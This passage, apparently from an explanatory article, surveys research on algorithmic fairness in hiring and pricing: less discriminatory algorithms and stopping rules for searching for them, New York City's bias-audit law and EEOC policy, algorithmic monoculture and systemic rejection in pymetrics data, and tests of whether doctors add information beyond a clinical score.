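Training usually involves chance, such as which records go into the training sample, so two runs of the same program can yield models that are equally accurate but disagree about particular people. One might pass 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, as in the example above, and the other 57 men and 47 women, for a ratio of 0.82. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and Emily Black, Raghavan and Barocas examined its implications in a 2022 paper. A firm that can choose between two equally accurate models has no obvious business reason to keep the one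 with the larger gap. Black, Barocas, Kim and two colleagues have since argued that firms, which control the training, should have to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning a model that serves the same business purpose with smaller disparities between groups.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, showed why a less discriminatory algorithm can't be defined simply as one that is at least as accurate as the firm's model, with a smaller disparity, on the available data. A rule that selects only the people in the developer's original data who turned out well, plus everyone who has applied since, would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new, but no employer could use it. A complex model can do something similar less visibly by memorizing its data. Developers guard against this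 by testing models on data they have set aside, but by the time a case reaches court, both sides may have seen all the data.

Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the firm's model on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap between groups. If the two models are of the same type, their results on representative data are a fair guide. If the firm uses a simple formula and the applicants propose a large neural network, a court has to judge whether the network's better results would hold for future applicants.

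A firm may have picked one of two models that looked identical in testing, only for data from later applicants to show that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues would judge the firm's past conduct on the data it had at the time, but would consider all the data when deciding which model it should use from now on. They leave it to courts to balance the two aims.

A firm might also object that equal selection rates necessarily cost accuracy when base rates differ. To see when this is true, measure a model's usefulness as U = TPR − λ·FPR. Here TPR is the share of suitable applicants it selects, FPR is the share of unsuitable applicants it selects, and λ is how much the employer minds the latter. Laufer and colleagues proved that a rule with no gap and at least the same usefulness exists whenever U is no higher than

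U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ the numbers of suitable and unsuitable applicants, and BR₁ and BR₂ the base rates, with Group 1 having the higher one.

Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are suitable, and λ is 1. A perfect model selects 50 men and 30 women. Closing the gap with the smallest loss of usefulness means adding 20 of the 120 unsuitable applicants, all of them women, which lowers usefulness from 1 to about 0.83. A more realistic model that selects 70% of suitable and 30% of unsuitable applicants has a usefulness of only 0.4, so closing the gap need not make it less useful. The theorem assumes that someone knows how every applicant would turn out. It refutes the claim that no better rule exists, but a developer may be unable to find one.

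Finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But a firm with full information about the population can efficiently find a rule as close to the least discriminatory one as it likes. The difficulty of the search is therefore a weak excuse for missing a large improvement.

Laufer and colleagues also tried a simple search on real data. They retrained a model 100 times on random resamples, chose the version with the smallest gap on one set of held-out data, and checked it on another. On census data about who earns more than $50,000, the gap shrank by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and 1 point for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful, but another type of model became less useful. On a small German credit dataset that already had little disparity, the search made no reliable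 difference.

The chosen random forest was actually the least discriminatory of the 100 only 37% of the time. So a firm that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to have a smaller gap, and Laufer and colleagues caution against punishing firms for that.

### When may a developer stop searching?

Lenders and their advisers have complained that a duty to search has no natural end, because the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, including Barocas and Raghavan, 2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem. If training one more model costs c and reducing the gap by one unit is worth b, the developer may stop when the expected reduction from the next model falls below c/b.

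The developer does not know that expected reduction, but can put a ceiling on it. It equals the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The improvement cannot exceed the current gap, since a gap cannot shrink below zero. For the chance, Hays and colleagues proved that after t models (t > 1) it is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

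where α is the accepted risk that the ceiling is wrong. With α at 5% and a best gap so far of 10 percentage points, the formula gives:

| Models trained | Ceiling on the chance of a better model | Ceiling on the expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 201 | 4.1% | 0.41 points |
| 1,001 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

A developer who would train another model only for an expected improvement of half a point could stop after about 160 models. The ceilings are deliberately cautious. Before any training, the chance that the 62nd model will beat the previous 61 is at most 1 in 62, or 1.6%. The ceiling is higher than this because it allows for an unlucky run and holds whenever the developer decides to stop. The developer can then show the calculation to a court as evidence that more retraining was unlikely to help.

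Hays and colleagues tested the method on income, employment and mortgage data. Gaps often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, the true gain from training another had fallen to hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The method typically trained tens of models more than necessary, and the excess was larger on the mortgage data. At their estimated cost of $0.00004 per model, this wasted little money, but commercial models can cost far more, and the gains from retraining would probably be smaller with larger datasets.

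The certificate covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a developer might do better by changing the inputs or the predicted outcome. The mathematics does not determine how much a smaller gap is worth, but it can reveal the value a firm implicitly placed on one. If a firm stops when more retraining would probably reduce the gap substantially at little expense, a court can infer that the firm cared little about reducing it.

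### Testimony and the state of the law

Raghavan first took this research to lawmakers in November 2020, when New York City was considering Int. 1894, a bill to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. In *Testimony of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020), he called the bill "a step in the right direction" and asked the city to specify what an audit must measure, require auditors to report differential validity, and interpret the results with caution. He noted that an audit cannot detect discrimination based on a trait the vendor does not record, such as sexual orientation or disability, and cannot certify that a tool is free of bias.

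Four days later, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2020) and 11 other groups, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, drew a harsher conclusion from the same evidence, citing the vendor study in a letter declining to support the bill as drafted.

The council passed an amended version by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation, as Fortune (2021) reported. The amended text, New York City Council's *Int 1894-2020* (2020), requires every audit to test for one thing, disparate impact across the race, ethnicity and sex categories on a federal form, the EEO-1. This was the specific standard Raghavan had asked for, but of a kind he had called insufficient. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors judged that enforcement ineffective. The city had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while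 the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The main federal regulator is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). In the vendor study, Raghavan and his coauthors had urged it to clarify how the law applies to removing bias from algorithms, and to reconsider what counts as validity when a model relies on correlations that nobody can explain, such as a link between vocal cadence and job performance. Raghavan and Kim both testified at the EEOC's hearing on hiring algorithms in January 2023, and the lawyer Christine Webber cited them in *AI Bias Panel Shows EEOC Should Ditch Four-Fifths Rule* (2023). The EEOC kept the four-fifths rule, but in guidance later that year it repeated that the rule is only a rule of thumb and no substitute for a test of statistical significance.

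Federal policy has since moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize its enforcement, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close charges that rested on it alone. In August 2026 the commission held a hearing on a proposal to abolish the EEO-1 and related reports, in which employers list their workers' race and sex. Raghu (2026), in *Testimony of Maya Raghu*, opposed the proposal on behalf of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. New York's audit law takes its categories from the EEO-1.

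The order did not change the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and applicants can still sue on their own. But to propose a less discriminatory algorithm, they would need the employer's data, and without a regulator to investigate, they would usually have to get it through the courts.

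## Algorithmic monoculture and the value of independent judgment

A discrimination case usually concerns one employer. But many employers buy their hiring algorithms from the same few vendors, so an applicant who applies elsewhere may face the same software again. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used algorithms from HireVue.

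The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out the harvest if every field holds the same crop. Likewise, if conditions change suddenly and a shared algorithm starts to fail, all its users make the same mistakes at once. Critics also worry about systemic rejection, in which every employer an applicant tries turns them down. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions, even in ordinary conditions and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the judgment it replaces.

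### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a value, the same for both firms, which neither firm can observe. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. A randomly chosen firm goes first and hires the top candidate on its ranking. The other firm then hires the top remaining candidate on its own ranking. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

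Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. The correct order is the most likely ranking, and each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a factor q, so a smaller q means a more accurate ranking. (Statisticians call this the Mallows model.) Let q be 0.5 for the human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm. A firm can then expect to hire someone of the following value:

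| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 1.236 each, slightly less than the 1.241 they would have got if neither had.

The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm, getting 1.472 on average instead of 1.429. But the firm that hires second drops from 1.054 to 1.000, which is more than the first firm gains. The second firm takes the runner-up when the ranking is shared, whereas its own evaluator would reassess everyone who is left and may notice a good candidate whom the first firm missed. The chance that neither firm hires the best candidate is 11.6% with separate evaluators and 12.7% with the shared algorithm.

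This happens only within a narrow range of accuracy, when the algorithm's q is between about 0.45 and 0.47. Below that range, the algorithm would be accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion. Above it, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better to keep its own evaluator.

### The theorem

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range exists for any level of human accuracy, provided that two conditions hold:

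- Preference for the first position: when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either ranking is worth more on average than the second person on that ranking.
- Preference for weaker competition: the firm that hires second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because that firm is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

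The preference for the first position is a reason to value independence. Suppose a committee has hired the top person on its list and needs one more. If the condition holds, the committee should meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh rather than take the runner-up.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then prefers its own evaluator, because it benefits from independence and gives up no accuracy. Suppose the algorithm improves until the firm is indifferent between the two. By the preference for weaker competition, the firm's evaluator would serve it better if the rival also used an evaluator, so both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. With a very slight further improvement, each firm strictly prefers to adopt the algorithm, but both are still worse off than if neither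 had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold with three candidates if the evaluation errors are normally distributed. They do not hold for every kind of error. In Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one simulated case with 15 candidates, a firm did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

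### How large is the loss?

In the example above, the loss is about half a percent. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss was about 4%. They left open how large the loss could be.

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and ranking methods, some shared and some private. They proved that if each firm picks the method that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of methods would achieve.

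Their argument compares the firms' actual hires with those they would make under the best combination of methods. Some of the latter will already have gone to firms earlier in line. If these people account for at least half of the total value, the firms have secured that half. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when the relevant firm's turn comes, and the firms could obtain at least that much on average by switching methods. Since no firm gains by switching, their actual hires must be worth at least as much.

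Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos conclude that monoculture is "not that bad". But a guarantee of half the value is weak, since employers could lose 40% of the value of their hires without violating it. The small examples are more reassuring, though they are only examples. The guarantee also assumes that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan had shown that without this assumption, adopting the algorithm can turn a positive total value into a negative one.

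### Does monoculture shut people out?

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan call the gap found in 2021 modest and review the other objections to monoculture. Hedden is the philosopher whose biased-coin example challenged the balance conditions for risk scores.

They do not find the objection from systemic rejection convincing. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Even when firms do share one, the runner-up at the first firm may be hired by the second as the best person still available. Monoculture changes who goes without a job, and it isn't clear that this is worse. A shared algorithm that ranks all members of some group at the bottom could exclude the whole group, while a mixture of algorithms might not. But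 a mixture can also leave someone jobless whom every algorithm ranks second, if each firm prefers a different person. Bias may also be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

This argument is about who gets a job. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a leading critic of monoculture, focuses on an earlier stage, when software determines which applications a recruiter will read. She argues that people whom every screen rejects could reasonably object if an easy alternative, such as adding some randomness, would let more of them reach a recruiter. Hedden and Raghavan reply that reaching a recruiter is often worth little to someone who still does not get the job.

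Creel also co-wrote *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, which has the best data so far on systemic rejection. The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, one of the two vendors that in 2019 had given the fullest account of removing bias. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then labeled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". About 42% of applications received a "do not recommend" label. The researchers treat these as rejections because recruiters with thousands of applications are unlikely to look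 at them.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines require each position to be analyzed separately. Among positions with enough data, about 11% had a statistically significant adverse impact on Black applicants and 5% on Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed. These figures probably understate the problem, since only 40% of applicants reported their race.

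Bommasani and colleagues studied systemic rejection among people who had applied for several positions. They found that 10% of those who applied for four positions got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If each model had independently rejected 42% of applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times (0.42⁴) and about 0.02% all ten times. The rate of systemic rejection also exceeded a more careful baseline, based on each position's actual rejection rate, for every number of applications.

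Part of the reason is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application. Another is that 42 of the models each served more than one employer, so a rejection by one meant a rejection by the others, though very few people applied to two employers with the same model. The researchers also scored each of 939 applicants with 495 models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52. But applicants who picked positions at random from a realistic set would need 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

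It is harder to say how much of the excess is due to monoculture. Real applicants differ in ability, so even separate recruiters would often agree on who is weak, and more people would be rejected everywhere than chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, rejections matched the independent baseline, but the résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences that would make separate recruiters agree. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through firms that use different vendors.

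The study tests for systemic rejection and is not evidence for or against the 2021 theorem. To test the theorem, researchers would need to know how well each firm's hires performed and whether the firms would have hired better people with their own evaluators.

### Learning about overlooked candidates

Monoculture can stop employers from learning, an objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling. An employer finds out how good an unusual kind of candidate is only by hiring one. If the first few happen to do badly, a shared algorithm may rank all similar people low, so nobody hires them and the mistake is never corrected. If employers use several algorithms that draw on different experience, at least one employer is more likely to give such people another chance.

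They tested this in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Firms with separate information hired better people over time and generated more knowledge about who the best candidates were than firms sharing one algorithm that had no more information than any single firm. But when a shared algorithm pooled everything the separate firms knew at the start, it led to the best hires and produced about as much knowledge as the separate algorithms did.

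Hedden and Raghavan concede that pooling may be impractical. To reproduce the judgment of hundreds of hiring managers, a vendor would have to ask them all for their opinions, which defeats much of the purpose of an algorithm. The simulation also assumes that every firm learns how the others' hires turned out, which real firms rarely disclose.

### When competition rewards being different

People who use generative AI to write advertisements or design logos have a reason to avoid producing what everyone else produces. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models this as a game in which each player uses an AI tool to produce one item. Each item has a value, and players who produce the same item each get less. Players can make a tool's output more or less varied, but they cannot change which items the tool is most likely to produce.

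In a simple case, two players choose between an item worth 3 and an item worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same one. A player with no competitor would always choose the first. With two players, each chooses the first item 80% of the time in equilibrium, but their expected total value would be highest if each chose it 60% of the time. That total is 3 if both always choose the first item, 3.6 in equilibrium and 3.8 at best. Raghavan proved that, in general, more competition leads to more varied output, though still less varied than would be best for everyone.

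Raghavan tested the idea on Scattergories, a word game in which players name something in a category that starts with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. In most of the experiments, matching players shared the point instead. Six small open-weight language models played 25 rounds, and players could choose how random a model's answers were. Llama 3.1 did best with a single player, giving a valid answer 92% of the time compared with 68% for Phi 3.5, but Phi 3.5 overtook it when there were more players. Making Llama's answers more random mostly added wrong answers, while Phi could produce many different correct ones. Rewording the prompt changed a model's answers much less than switching models did.

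In a similar test, four image generators drew app icons. Variety again increased with competition, and the generator that was best on average did not take the whole market. These models are now old, so the result is little evidence of which current model is best. But it shows that a benchmark that tests each model alone can misrank models for competitive uses.

### When firms gain from sharing mistakes

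In pricing, competition can have the opposite effect. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025), Jo, Creel, Raghavan and colleagues studied two firms that sell the same product and use algorithms to predict which customers need a discount.

Suppose two firms each use an algorithm that classifies 80% of customers correctly. If the algorithms' errors are independent, a customer who cannot afford the full price has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of being offered a discount by at least one firm. If the algorithms are identical, the chance falls to 80%. A customer who can afford the full price has a 36% chance of being offered a discount by mistake if the errors are independent, and a 20% chance if the algorithms are identical. Jo and colleagues proved that customers are always worse off when the errors are more closely correlated, as long as the firms follow their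 algorithms.

The firms may be better off with identical algorithms, because when one charges a customer the full price, its rival won't be offering that customer a discount. This matters most when customers shop around. In one case, where customers who could afford either price took the lower one 90% of the time, the firms earned more with identical algorithms that were right 60% of the time than with independent ones that were right 72% of the time.

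In an experiment on census data, with income above $50,000 standing in for willingness to pay, two firms could choose between a simple model and a more accurate one. The simple models made more similar errors than the more accurate ones, even when trained on different people. Under some conditions, both firms earned more with the simple model, and neither had a reason to switch on its own.

Under US antitrust law, an agreement to fix prices is illegal, but independently making similar choices usually is not. Jo and colleagues suggest that if a firm deliberately chooses a worse model to match a competitor's, courts could treat that choice as evidence of collusion. They have shown that firms could profit from doing this, but have no evidence yet that any firm has.

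### What doctors add to a score

A person who judges less accurately than an algorithm can still know something the algorithm does not. Raghavan has studied this with Alur, Shah and doctors from the Yale School of Medicine, using records of 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with gastrointestinal bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score rates such patients using nine recorded facts, including pulse and blood pressure. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients to hospital, although only about 42% turned out to need it. The doctors made the right choice for 55% of patients and admitted 99% of those who needed hospital care. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been the right choice for 60% of patients and would have admitted 98% of those who needed care.

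*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether doctors add information that would be lost if the score replaced them. The test pairs patients whose recorded facts are nearly identical and repeatedly swaps the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If doctors relied only on the recorded facts, the swapped decisions would match the patients' outcomes about as well as the real ones. The real decisions matched better, so the doctors had apparently noticed something that was not in the data, perhaps by examining or talking to the patient.

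*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to use this knowledge. The researchers sort patients into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell one patient from another, then check whether doctors' decisions still predict outcomes in each group. If they do, the prediction for that group also uses the doctor's opinion. Otherwise, it relies on the algorithm. The researchers proved that, with enough data, this combination predicts at least as well as the best algorithm of that type, up to a small error.

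Patients count as having needed care if they received urgent treatment, which is more likely once a doctor has admitted them. The doctors' decisions could therefore have helped produce the outcomes they seemed to predict. The researchers expect this effect to be limited, because a separate specialist usually decides on the treatment and the data also identify discharged patients who had to come back.
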